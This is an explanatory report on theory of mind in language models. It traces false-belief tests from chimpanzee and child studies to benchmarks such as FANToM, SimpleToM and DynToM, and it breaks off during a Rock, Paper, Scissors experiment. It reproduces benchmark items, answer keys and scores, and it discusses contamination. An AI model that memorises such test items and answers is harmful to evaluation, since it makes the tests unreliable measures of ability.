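# Theory of mind and collective mind in language agents

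## What does it mean to model another agent's mind?

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to predict or explain their behaviour. A man uses it when he sees his neighbour patting her pockets on the doorstep and supposes that she thinks she has lost her keys. Psychologists have studied the ability in apes and children since the late 1970s. More recently, computer scientists have looked for it in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and in language agents. A language agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, uses tools or exchanges messages over several steps. It may book a table, negotiate a price or share a programming job with other agents. Such work should go better if the agent can tell what the other parties know and want. Testing whether it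 can is difficult, and researchers met many of the same problems decades ago when they studied a chimpanzee.

### The question about chimpanzees

The term "theory of mind" comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether a chimpanzee attributes mental states to anyone. They called the ability a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly, and because a system of inferences about them can predict behaviour. François Quesque, who researches social cognition, told The Transmitter in 2024 that the phrase once meant a naive theory of how the mind works and later came to mean an ability. He and a large group of specialists now prefer "mentalizing" (Quesque, Apperly and colleagues, 2024, *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*), but most work on language models has kept the older term.

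Premack and Woodruff's subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee with a long history of laboratory training. They showed her 30-second videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach bananas. The bananas hung overhead, lay outside the bars, or lay outside with a box in the way, and in the last tape heavy cement blocks weighed the box down. The trainer froze the tape near its end, handed Sarah two photographs, one of which showed the solution, and left the room to avoid giving her cues. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors concerned the cement blocks. She also matched a key to an actor locked in a cage, and a burning paper wick to an actor shivering beside a dead heater.

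Premack and Woodruff interpreted Sarah's choices as a sign that she thought the man wanted the bananas and knew how to reach them. But she could also have recognised a familiar sequence of events and picked the picture that completed it, or considered what she would do in his place. They conceded that they could not tell from the first experiment which explanation was right.

### Why the test needs a false belief

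Several commentators on the paper, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saw that a better test would require the other agent to hold a false belief. *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task* (Bloom and German, 2000) explains why. Suppose that A knows there is chocolate in a basket and sees B searching for food. A may expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without any idea of what B believes. If A knows the facts, a prediction based on B's belief will differ from one based on the facts only when B's belief is false.

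The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner built a test for children on this point in 1983. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified it two years later into what is now the standard version, the Sally-Anne task:

1. Sally puts a chocolate in her basket and leaves.
2. While she is away, Anne takes the chocolate out of the basket and puts it in a box.
3. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for the chocolate.

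The child has watched everything and knows that the chocolate is in the box, so a child who answers from that knowledge says "the box". To say "the basket", the child has to work from what Sally saw and missed. As Leslie (2000) notes, the prediction also depends on Sally's desire, because she would not go to the basket if she didn't want the chocolate.

Four-year-olds tend to pass, while younger children tend to name the box. Rakoczy (2022), in *Foundations of theory of mind and its development in early childhood*, takes passing as a sign that children have developed meta-representation, the capacity to represent how somebody else represents the world. A simpler ability appears at about nine months, when infants begin to keep track of what others see and what goals they pursue. On Rakoczy's account, this already lets them enter into shared intentionality, activities with joint goals and joint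 attention that people undertake as a "we". Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of work after Premack and Woodruff and placed chimpanzees at roughly this level. They found solid evidence that chimpanzees understand the goals, perceptions and knowledge of others, but at the time no evidence that they understand false beliefs.

An agent's point of view can also differ from another's without being wrong. In Rakoczy's example, Eve sees Adam go into a house but does not know that he is the new mayor. She will go in if she is looking for Adam but not if she is looking for the mayor, even though she has no false beliefs about the house.

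Bloom and German would keep the false-belief task and give up only its role as the measure of theory of mind, a slightly weaker position than their title suggests. Children can fail the task for reasons unrelated to understanding minds, since three-year-olds also fail when asked what an outdated photograph shows, which involves no beliefs. Children who fail it also plainly understand a good deal about other people. On their view, we therefore learn little from a failure, while a success by a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be a major finding. This asymmetry does not carry over to language models, which, unlike young children, may have been trained on text about the task. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) remarks that false-belief tasks almost certainly featured in the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020.

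### Orders of belief

Beliefs can be about other beliefs, and the depth of nesting is called the order. Premack and Woodruff give an example with three people. "John thinks he will win" is a first-order attribution because it describes one person's thought about the world. "Mary knows that John thinks he will win" is second order. "Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win" is third order, and it can be true even if John has no chance of winning. Premack and Woodruff guessed that about four such steps are enough to make people uncomfortable.

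The Sally-Anne task is first order. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably*, a study of people with Alzheimer's dementia, describes Perner and Wimmer's second-order test, which uses a similar story. A boy puts something in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it. Unlike Sally, the boy sees the object being moved, but his mother does not notice him watching. Respondents must say where the mother thinks he will look. The correct answer is the cupboard, so a respondent who reports where the object is, or where the boy will really look, gets it wrong. If this nesting of knowledge never stops, so that everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on, the result is common knowledge.

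### Theory, simulation and behaviour reading

According to the view psychologists call theory-theory, people predict what others will do from general assumptions about how minds produce actions, much as they hold assumptions about how dropped objects fall. The central assumption is that people do what they believe will get them what they want. If Sally wants the chocolate and believes it is in the basket, an observer can predict that she will look there. Some theorists compare the child to a scientist who forms hypotheses about people and tests them against experience, while others think the framework is innate (Cuzzolin, 2026, *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*). The philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition* (1978) that an observer has to infer beliefs and desires together, because behaviour reveals what someone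 believes only on assumptions about what they want, and vice versa. If Sally walks past the basket, she may know the chocolate has been moved, or she may not be hungry.

Simulation theory does without most of this apparatus. People use their own minds as the model. They imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, notice what they would then decide, and expect the other to decide the same. This works to the extent that minds are alike. Premack and Woodruff considered a simple form of it, which they called empathy, and reasoned that an animal which only puts itself in the actor's place should not care who the actor is. But Sarah chose the photograph of a good outcome eight times out of eight for Keith, her favourite trainer, and only twice out of eight for a man she did not much like. The other six times she chose a mishap, such as the man falling over the box. Premack and Woodruff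 counted this against the empathy account, though she may have been choosing what she would like to see happen, in which case the result is little evidence of how she predicts anyone's behaviour. They also noticed that the two accounts overlap, since simulating a three-year-old requires knowing what a three-year-old knows.

Behaviour reading, the rival to both, predicts what others will do from regularities in their behaviour, without representing their mental states. The rule "people look for things where they last put them" gives the right answer to the Sally-Anne task without mentioning belief. Premack and Woodruff replied that learned sequences fail in novel situations. Bennett thought the best reply concerned complexity. If a chimpanzee sees someone turn a key while a man is looking away, or sneak a box off behind a screen, and such details keep changing, a purely behavioural route to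 the right predictions becomes dauntingly long, whereas a single assumption about what the man believes covers every case.

Bennett's argument did not settle the matter for primatologists. Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, surveyed twenty years of claims about apes and saw no substantial progress. Call (2001) proposed an intermediate view, that chimpanzees learn cues but also draw general knowledge from them that they can apply to new problems. Bennett's argument is weaker still for language models, because it assumes that a long list of rules is hard to acquire. A system trained on an enormous quantity of text may be able to store such a list. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* raises the possibility that a model could match human scores by memorising patterns in its training data and interpolating between them.

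All these accounts concern what a system represents and predicts, not whether it has conscious experience. Bennett observed in the same commentary that a large store of fitting replies is not in itself evidence of consciousness. Likewise, an agent might track everyone's beliefs perfectly without feeling anything.

### What a valid test has to exclude

Many theory-of-mind tests do not measure theory of mind. In *What Do Theory-of-Mind Tasks Actually Measure?*, Quesque and Rossetti (2020) examined the classic tests and found that most do not require the participant to represent another's mental state. They proposed two criteria that language-model researchers have since adopted.

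The non-merging criterion requires the respondent to keep the other's mental state separate from their own. *FANToM* (2023), which introduced a conversation-based test of language models, illustrates it with a TV remote. If you and your friend both believe the remote is on the sofa, and you say your friend thinks it is there, nobody can tell whether you have reported your friend's belief or your own. The criterion turns Dennett's point about true beliefs into a general rule for designing tests.

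A test meets the mentalizing criterion only if simpler processes cannot account for success on it. Someone who sees a person laughing and says "joy" may only have told one kind of face from another. According to the analysis that *The theory of mind construct in adulthood* adopts, Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test in which people recognise mental states from pictures of eyes, fails the criterion for the same reason, while false-belief tasks meet it. In a written test, the simpler process is often word matching. *FANToM* warns that if the correct answer shares many words with a prominent passage of the story, a model can find it without considering anyone's beliefs.

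Children may be able to pass even the false-belief task without representing Sally's belief. A child could reason that Sally was not there, that people who were not there get things wrong, and that the wrong place is the basket. Rakoczy and Oktay-Gür (2020) discuss heuristics like this and the puzzling finding that children who pass the false-belief task often fail a matched version in which the character's belief is true. This finding seems to favour the heuristic explanation. A true-belief test is a useful control for the false-belief task, though passing it alone does not show that a child represents beliefs.

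### From reader to participant

In most theory-of-mind tests, a language model reads the whole story, including Anne's trick, and has to set aside what Sally missed. *FANToM* describes such a model as an omniscient observer. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) objects that this set-up often erases the distinction between one's own mental state and others', which the non-merging criterion requires.

A language agent at work sees only its instructions, the messages it has received and what its tools return. It has to infer what its partners have seen from what they say and do. The agent can also be mistaken itself, like Sally in the Sally-Anne test, and look for a file in a folder after a colleague has moved it. Its own actions also change the beliefs it is trying to track. If it writes "the file is in the new folder", it gives its reader a belief, true or false, and has to account for that belief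 from then on.

*Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez, 2026) tests models on constructed conversations with several of these features. In one, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that he can book on the day. Ben, the restaurant's manager, knows that guests must give 24 hours' notice. Each has private information, and Alex learns the rule partway through, so the correct answer to "what does Alex believe?" changes during the conversation. The models still only read these conversations and answered multiple-choice questions about them.

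### What counts as evidence

Answers to questions are the easiest evidence to collect and score. They can bear on two abilities that *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) distinguishes. Explicit theory of mind is correctly stating what another agent believes or wants. Applied theory of mind, as the paper defines it, is using that mental state to predict behaviour, anticipate consequences or evaluate actions. For language agents, it makes sense to also include choosing one's own action based on what another agent believes or wants. "Where does Sally think the chocolate is?" tests explicit theory of mind, and "Where will she look?" tests applied theory of mind. Success on one does not guarantee success on the other.

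An agent's choices in an interaction are closer to what it has to do in practice than its answers to questions are. Bennett recommended testing chimpanzees by their choices in 1978. He worried that nobody knew what Sarah took her task with the photographs to be, and suggested giving the animal a coordination problem instead, in which her best move depends on what her partner is about to do. Her move would then show what she expected of the partner. Bloom and German recount an experiment by the psychologist Daniela O'Neill with two-year-olds, who would fail the Sally-Anne task. The children watched someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf, and later needed a parent's help to get it down. They named the toy and gestured towards its place more often when the parent had been out of the room while it was put there. But choices are harder to interpret than answers. An agent may do well in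 a game because a fixed habit happens to suit that game, or do badly because it plans poorly despite having a correct idea of its opponent.

Premack and Woodruff could not draw on evidence from internal representations. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it computes its reply, and researchers with access to these numbers can check whether they carry information about what a character believes, separately from what is true in the story. The model may not use that information in its answer, so stronger experiments change the numbers and test whether the model's answer about the character changes too.

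## Can language models say what someone in a story believes?

In early 2023, many researchers began giving language models the false-belief task. Kosinski (2023), in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, tested models released at different times on 40 such tasks. Models from before 2020 solved almost none. The first GPT-3, from May 2020, solved about 40%, similar to three-and-a-half-year-old children, and a version from January 2022 solved 70%, similar to six-year-olds. Kosinski suggested that the ability had emerged as a by-product of training on language.

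### Stories with one detail changed

Some of Kosinski's tasks followed the Sally-Anne story. Others used another classic design, unexpected contents, in which what a container holds doesn't match its label. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She reads the label but cannot see inside. The model then continues a sentence such as "She believes that the bag is full of", and the researcher looks at the probability it assigns to each possible next word. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" 99%. When the sentence was about what Sam sees on opening the bag, it gave "popcorn" 100%, so it had not lost track of the contents.

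*Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (Ullman, 2023) changed the story so that the bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" is transparent. Sam can now see the popcorn, so the label should no longer matter, but GPT-3.5 still gave a 95% probability that she believes the bag contains chocolate. It made the same mistake when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her to ignore the label (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In a story modelled on the Sally-Anne test, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box, yet GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket.

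GPT-3.5 answered at least one question about the altered stories correctly. When the sentence about the transparent bag ended "She loves eating", it rated "popcorn" more likely, by 58% to 36%. Ullman first reported a wrong answer here too, but later traced it to an extra space in his prompt, which has no bearing on what Sam believes.

Ullman thought that such failures should outweigh a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy products right but cannot multiply 213 by 261, we conclude that it memorised the easy ones, rather than giving it 99% for multiplication. Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, reached a similar view using six tasks. Their title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. They found that the models had some real ability, but it was far from robust, and their trouble with adversarial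 examples suggested that they relied on shallow shortcuts.

It is less clear why models fail when the bag is transparent. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, changed the story in small steps and found that models often fail to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. If so, the models may reason about beliefs well enough once they have the right facts. But knowing that people learn from what they see is an early part of theory of mind, so missing this inference is still at least partly a failure of theory of mind.

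Kosinski's final version, *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024), used much stricter scoring. Each of the 40 tasks now had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief is true, and reversed versions of all four. To solve a task, a model had to give sixteen correct answers across the eight stories. The November 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 20% of the tasks, while an older version had solved 70% under the original scoring. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds.

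### Comparisons with adults

Ullman assumes that people would find his alterations trivial. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, checked this with 757 participants. The GPT models did badly, as in Ullman's tests, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Some of these stories may simply be confusing, so a model's failure on them is weaker evidence than it first seemed.

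In their main experiment, Strachan and colleagues compared 250 people with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, each of which took the tests in 15 separate chats. The people and all three models did almost perfectly on ordinary false beliefs. GPT-4 did better than people at irony, hints and stories about things like misdirection, but worse on faux pas. In one faux pas story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa tells her they are horrible. GPT-4 correctly answered that Jill would feel hurt, but when asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, it answered that the story did not make this clear.

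That answer could come from a failure to work out Lisa's state of mind, or from reluctance to commit to it. Strachan and colleagues therefore asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't, and GPT-4 got every item right. LLaMA2-70B had beaten people on the original version, but the correct answer to the key question was always that the speaker didn't know. The follow-up suggested that LLaMA2-70B tended to give that answer whatever the story.

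Street, Siy and colleagues (2026) made a larger comparison of people and models on nested beliefs in *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks*. They wrote seven stories of about 200 words each, with true-or-false statements about what the characters think about each other's thoughts. They collected 29,259 responses from people in the UK and tested the models between February 2023 and January 2024. They count the reader's own thought as one order, so their second order is first order in this report. The table uses the lower count and gives the percentage of correct answers.

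| Order of belief | GPT-4 | Flan-PaLM (Google) | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 100 | 96 |
| Second | 95 | 95 | 93 |
| Third | 73 | 79 | 82 |
| Fourth | 82 | 77 | 98 |
| Fifth | 93 | 71 | 82 |

Street and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 outperforms adults at the highest order, but their significance test does not support this. The only reliable difference between GPT-4 and people was at fourth order, where people did better. The researchers also tested each order with only 14 statements, shown under four conditions, so one or two odd statements could produce the dip at third order, though they looked for such a fault and found none. The figures for people are probably higher than a typical person's, because the researchers took the majority answer of roughly fifty people for each statement, and a majority is usually right more often than its members.

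### FANToM

Most of this research stayed close to the original tasks. *A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) covers 58 papers and finds that most used false-belief tests, usually on GPT models. *FANToM* replaced the stories with small talk. In its 256 conversations, people leave to fetch a coffee or take a phone call, then return without having heard what the others said in the meantime. The model has to work out who heard what from when people left and returned, whereas a story might include a sentence like "Carlos did not see this", which more or less gives the answer away.

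Each set of questions concerns a fact that one person missed. In the paper's main example, Kailey goes to get coffee, and while she is away Linda, David and Sally talk about Linda's dog, a golden retriever. Five types of question follow:

1. What breed would Kailey think Linda's dog is? The model chooses between "a golden retriever" and "she does not know". The second is correct.
2. Who knows the correct answer to the question "What is the breed of Linda's dog?" The model has to list Linda, David and Sally.
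3. Does David know the correct answer to that question? Yes. The model answers the same question for every character, and for Kailey the answer is no.
4. Who knows that Linda has a golden retriever? The list is the same as before, but this time the model does not have to find the breed first.
5. Does Sally know that Linda has a golden retriever? Yes, and again the model answers for every character.

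A sixth type of question repeats the first without giving options. The "All" score leaves it out and counts a set only if every answer to the other five types is right. A model that answers everything correctly except that it puts Kailey on the list in question 4 gets nothing for the set. The score is this strict because all five types depend on who was there when Linda's dog came up. A model that puts Kailey on one list but not the other cannot have been working from a consistent record of who heard what. The paper calls such partial success "illusory" theory of mind.

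The score also magnifies small error rates. A model that got each type right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would score only 59 on "All".

In 2023, GPT-4 chose the right belief in 73.3% of sets but gave the right list for question 2 in 37.8%. Its "All" score was 12.3, or 26.6 when prompted to think step by step. When the researchers ran the same version of GPT-4 again in October, the score without that instruction fell from 12.3 to 4.1.

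The human score of 87.5 also needs careful interpretation. It comes from eleven computer science students, who answered 32 sets of questions between them and got 28 entirely right. The researchers did not ask them the yes-or-no questions because these seemed redundant after the lists, so the students had fewer chances to make a mistake than the models did.

### The re-run of 2026

A 2026 re-run tested newer models on 174 of the benchmark's 870 sets, chosen to keep the original mix of question difficulty and conversation length. GPT-5.5 scored 67.4 on "All", and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro all scored above 60. This is a big improvement even on the 26.6 that GPT-4 reached by thinking step by step, which may be the fairer comparison for models that commonly reason before they answer. The re-run also graded answers with a language model instead of text matching, but this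 probably explains little of the rise, because it matters most for free-text beliefs, which "All" leaves out. All four models are older than the strongest models of December 2026, so the remaining gap to the students may have narrowed since.

The newer models, like GPT-4, did much better at choosing between two beliefs than at listing everyone who knew something. One of the two kinds of error that stood out was assuming that a character knew something said before they arrived. For example, Josue describes volunteering in a remote village in Ecuador before Nathaniel joins the conversation. Opus 4.8 answered as if Nathaniel had heard the story, on the grounds that Josue had told it to the group.

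The second error is excessive caution. In one conversation Tatianna talks about using her own difficulties to help others, and Cash hears Jada congratulate Tatianna on turning a challenge into an opportunity. That should be enough to show what Cash has learned, but GPT-5.5's answer required someone to state it explicitly. Models that do this leave people off the lists. The error resembles GPT-4's answer about Lisa and the curtains. As in that case, it is hard to tell whether the model failed to work out what Cash knows or applied a higher standard of proof than the answer key.

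In at least one set, the answer key is doubtful. Collin explains his family's New Year's Eve tradition while Elena is there. Elena leaves, and later Nina comes in and says that she is back. Collin greets her as Elena. The question is whether Collin believes that Nina knows about the tradition. The key says he does not, because Nina was absent when he explained it. The model answered that he does, because he takes her for Elena. The model's answer seems at least as good, and it requires recognizing that Collin is wrong about who is in front of him, which is harder than checking who was in the room. The confusion probably arose because the researchers generated the conversations with a prompt that describes any character who joins as coming back, even a newcomer. Nobody has published a count of how many sets have faults like this, so we don't know how close to 100 even a perfect reader could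 score.

### Do reasoning models resist the altered stories?

Many recent models, after training that rewards correct solutions, produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested whether this makes them less easily misled. They wrote new stories modelled on Ullman's alterations, since newer models might have seen the originals during training. In one story, Jake finds a shoe box full of toys. In another, Adu leaves a flower in a room and Lin moves it. An answer earned full marks only if the reasoning behind it was also right. Because Claude's reasoning could be switched on or off, the two modes could be compared fairly directly. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect, and each figure averages the two questions about a story.

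| What changes in the story | Claude, reasoning | Claude, no reasoning | GPT-5 | DeepSeek R1 | Grok-3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The labelled box is transparent | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The character cannot read | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
| A trusted friend reveals the contents | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| The character wrote the label himself | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Lin tells Adu about the move by phone | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
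| The flower moves between transparent containers | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| The flower moves from on top of one container to another | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Reasoning clearly helped Claude with the first five stories. In one, Jake has just put toys in a box and written "nike shoes" on it. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake would believe the box held shoes, because the label would override his memory. When asked why, Claude reversed itself and correctly explained that Jake knew what he had put there. De Haan and colleagues consider this typical. They think the models could already solve such problems, and that reasoning mostly helps them do so more reliably.

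Almost every model failed on the last two stories. When Adu returns, the flower is in plain view, so he should see where it is. Claude's reasoning summary instead described the story as a classic false-belief task and concluded that Adu would look where he had left the flower. De Haan and colleagues suggest that only someone who can picture the room would find these alterations easy.

But the wording of the stories may also explain the zeros. In Ullman's version of the last alteration, John looks around the room when he comes back. In De Haan and colleagues' version, Adu only enters the room, and the story then adds that he doesn't know what happened while he was away. A reader could reasonably take the question to be about what Adu thinks as he enters. De Haan and colleagues did not test people on their stories, and people had failed half of the earlier alterations, so the zeros are hard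 to interpret.

The ParaphrasedToMi benchmark, a reworded set of Sally-Anne stories with true-belief controls, provides better evidence that reasoning models attribute false beliefs to characters whose beliefs are true. Hyunwoo Kim and others published results on it in 2025, which de Haan and colleagues reproduce. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered 100% of the false-belief questions correctly but only 36% of the true-belief ones, so a test of false beliefs alone would have suggested that it had mastered the task. GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, answered 38.5% of the false-belief questions and 80.5% of the true-belief ones correctly.

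### What someone believed earlier

People often need to know what somebody used to believe. If Alex turns up at the restaurant without a booking, it helps to remember his old assumption that he could book on the day. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with 5,794 questions about their constructed conversations. There were four options, so guessing would give 25%. The six models were small or already old by March 2026, when the study appeared, and their average scores were:

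| Question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| When did the person's belief change? | 67.5 |
| What does the person believe after the change? | 63.9 |
| What does one person think the other believes? | 47.2 |
| What does someone wrongly assume? | 44.7 |
| What did the person believe before the change? | 27.7 |

The models could usually say that Alex had changed his mind, and when, but did barely better than chance at saying what he had thought before. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to recency, with the updated belief interfering with the earlier one. The weakest scores fit that explanation well. LLaMA 3.1-8B answered only 12.1% of the questions about earlier beliefs correctly, far below chance, so something must have drawn it to a wrong option. In the published example, one of the wrong options is Alex's current belief.

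The best model, LLaMA 3.3-70B, reached 40.9%, well short of its 71.3% for current beliefs. However, larger models tended to do better, and nobody has yet shown that the problem persists in the strongest ones. The study also has no human scores for comparison. Nguyen and colleagues describe the difficulty as one of memory, though the models had the conversation in their prompt and could in principle have gone back to the earlier turns. This is a little encouraging for language agents, which could keep dated notes of what each person believed instead of having to recover it from the transcript.

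### What moves the scores

The most common worry about all of these results is contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4's training data probably included the older tests. If models had only memorised the wording, they should have done worse on new stories, but mostly they did not. Strachan and colleagues wrote new items for every published test in their battery, and GPT-4 did about as well on these as on the originals.

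Even if a test is reworded, a model may have learned the pattern of the task, which is a subtler kind of contamination. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, point out that a model trained on false-belief tasks would probably find false beliefs in any story with a similar structure, such as one with a transparent container. o1-preview's poor score on true beliefs and Claude's remark about a classic false-belief task both look like examples of this. Contamination can therefore lower a score as well as raise it. Pang and colleagues ask for tests with radically different patterns, not just new names and objects. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, investigate the question by looking inside the models.

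Publishing a test makes it less useful for later models. Ullman declined to provide a systematic set of alterations for this reason, and admitted in a footnote that his paper was probably making future researchers' work harder. *FANToM* has been public, answers included, since October 2023. The 2026 re-run used the original questions, so some of the rise from 12.3 to 67.4 may reflect exposure to them.

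A model's theory of mind score means little without the exact question, because the question's format matters about as much as its content. A model that guesses between two options will be right half the time, but it has little chance of guessing an exact list of names. Even the order of the options can matter. GPT-3.5 answered "true" 43.9% of the time when Street and colleagues asked whether a statement was "true or false", but only 22.9% of the time when they asked whether it was "false or true". The order didn't affect GPT-4 or people. On faux pas questions, GPT-4 scored well below people at first, but got a perfect score when the question asked what was more likely.

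Seeing the whole conversation makes the test harder in one way, because the model has to set aside what Kailey missed, as Opus 4.8 failed to do with Nathaniel. But it also makes the test easier, because the text contains everything needed to work out who knows what. A model in Kailey's place would have no record of the conversation it missed and would have to guess from the others' remarks that it had happened.

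A model with a complete record still does better if someone has picked out the relevant part. The 2023 scores above are for a shortened version of each conversation, which kept only the part around one person's absence. GPT-4's score fell from 12.3 to 4.5 when it was given the whole conversation. A language agent that works with the same people for weeks has a much longer record to search, and it also has to notice that someone's absence matters without being asked what that person thinks.

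## Do they use what they know about others when they act?

A model that correctly answers a question about what someone believes may not use that knowledge when nobody asks. It would then have explicit theory of mind without applied theory of mind. Saxena and colleagues point to clinical research on people who similarly identify others' beliefs correctly but fail to use them when predicting what others will do.

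### Mouldy crisps

Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test that scores the two abilities separately. It has 1,147 stories, each two sentences long. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. Three questions follow:

1. Awareness: is Mary likely to know about the mould? No.
2. Behaviour: will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? She will pay.
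3. Judgement: Mary paid for the crisps. Was that reasonable? Yes, because she had no way of knowing.

The awareness question tests explicit theory of mind, and the other two test applied theory of mind. The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so a model has to infer that nobody can see inside a closed can. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the 21 models, where guessing would give 50%.

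| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 97.8 | 58.2 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

Many of the judgement scores are far below the 50 expected from guessing, so something led these models to the wrong answer, most likely the fact that the reader knows about the mould. In another story, Emily has hidden a venomous snake in her toolbox, and her neighbour sees her carrying it to the community garden. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the snake was dangerous, and concluded that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control. It assumed that the neighbour knew or suspected what was in the box. A three-year-old makes much the same mistake when they expect Sally to look where the chocolate really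 is.

The awareness scores probably overstate the models' understanding, though. The main character is unaware in every story, so the correct answer is always "no", and a model that tends to say "no" would do well without understanding anything. Llama-3.2-1B scored 91.8% on awareness while the larger Llama-3.2-3B scored 62.1%, which looks more like a difference in how often they say "no" than in understanding. The behaviour question doesn't have this flaw, so the models' difficulty with it is the more reliable finding.

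### What a reminder recovers

Gu and colleagues also included the awareness question and the model's answer to it in the prompt when asking about behaviour or judgement. With this reminder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o improved to 82.8% on behaviour but only to 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference, and asking the models to think step by step helped less than the reminder in almost every case.

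In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues studied the gap in three smaller models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 99.4% of the awareness questions correctly but only 28.9% of the behaviour questions. Its average over all three kinds of question was 51.5%, which doesn't show this difference. The reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%. Gu and colleagues had measured 88.1% on awareness and 38.5% on behaviour for a model of the same name, so the gap was large in both studies, but its size depends on the testing procedure.

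Saxena and colleagues consider two explanations. The missing-capacity hypothesis is that the model lacks some of the reasoning that connects a belief to the behaviour it produces. The unused-competence hypothesis is that the model has the relevant knowledge but doesn't apply it consistently. Better prompts might be enough to fix unused competence, but a missing capacity would call for a better model.

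The improvement after the reminder supports the view that Llama has an ability it doesn't use. The reminder contains the fact that Mary doesn't know about the mould, but not that people in her position pay for their crisps, so Llama must have had some grasp of that already. But the reminder also supplies an intermediate conclusion and a hint that it matters, so it would help even a model that could never take both steps on its own. Noticing that Mary's ignorance is relevant is arguably a capacity in itself, and a language agent needs it, since nobody will remind it at the right moment.

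Saxena and colleagues also gave the models examples with answers from the same family of stories. Llama's behaviour score rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, but its judgement score fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the examples had taught it to take Mary's ignorance into account, both scores should have risen. It may instead have learned which kind of answer to give. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that they did not isolate this effect in a related experiment. They also caution that if no prompt or example helps, the capacity may be missing, or the researchers may not have found the right prompt.

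One result suggests that knowing the relevant beliefs is not enough for some models to answer questions correctly. On DynToM, a benchmark about mental states that change over time, Llama answered only 22.0% of the questions correctly and Qwen-2.5-7B 42.2%, even when they were given a table of the characters' correct mental states. Each question has seven or eight options.

The three models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The gap was also much smaller on OpenToM, which uses longer stories, at no more than 8.5 percentage points, and on DynToM Qwen did better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. The 70-point gap is therefore one small model's result on one benchmark, though GPT-5's scores on SimpleToM show that larger models can have a gap too.

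### Predicting a move and answering it

Even the behaviour question asks only what somebody else will do. *Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) argues that most benchmarks therefore measure the wrong thing. It calls the ability to predict others "literal" theory of mind and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. This differs from SimpleToM's related distinction, since predicting what Mary will do counts as applied in SimpleToM but literal in *Position*. The paper argues that tests designed for people assume that people act consistently on what they expect. If a person expects you to play Rock, we assume that they will play Paper, so it is enough to ask what they expect. Language models may not act consistently on what they predict.

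Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured how well a model adapted by its regret, the reward it missed compared with the best possible play against that opponent:

regret = (r\*₁ − r₁) + (r\*₂ − r₂) + … + (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

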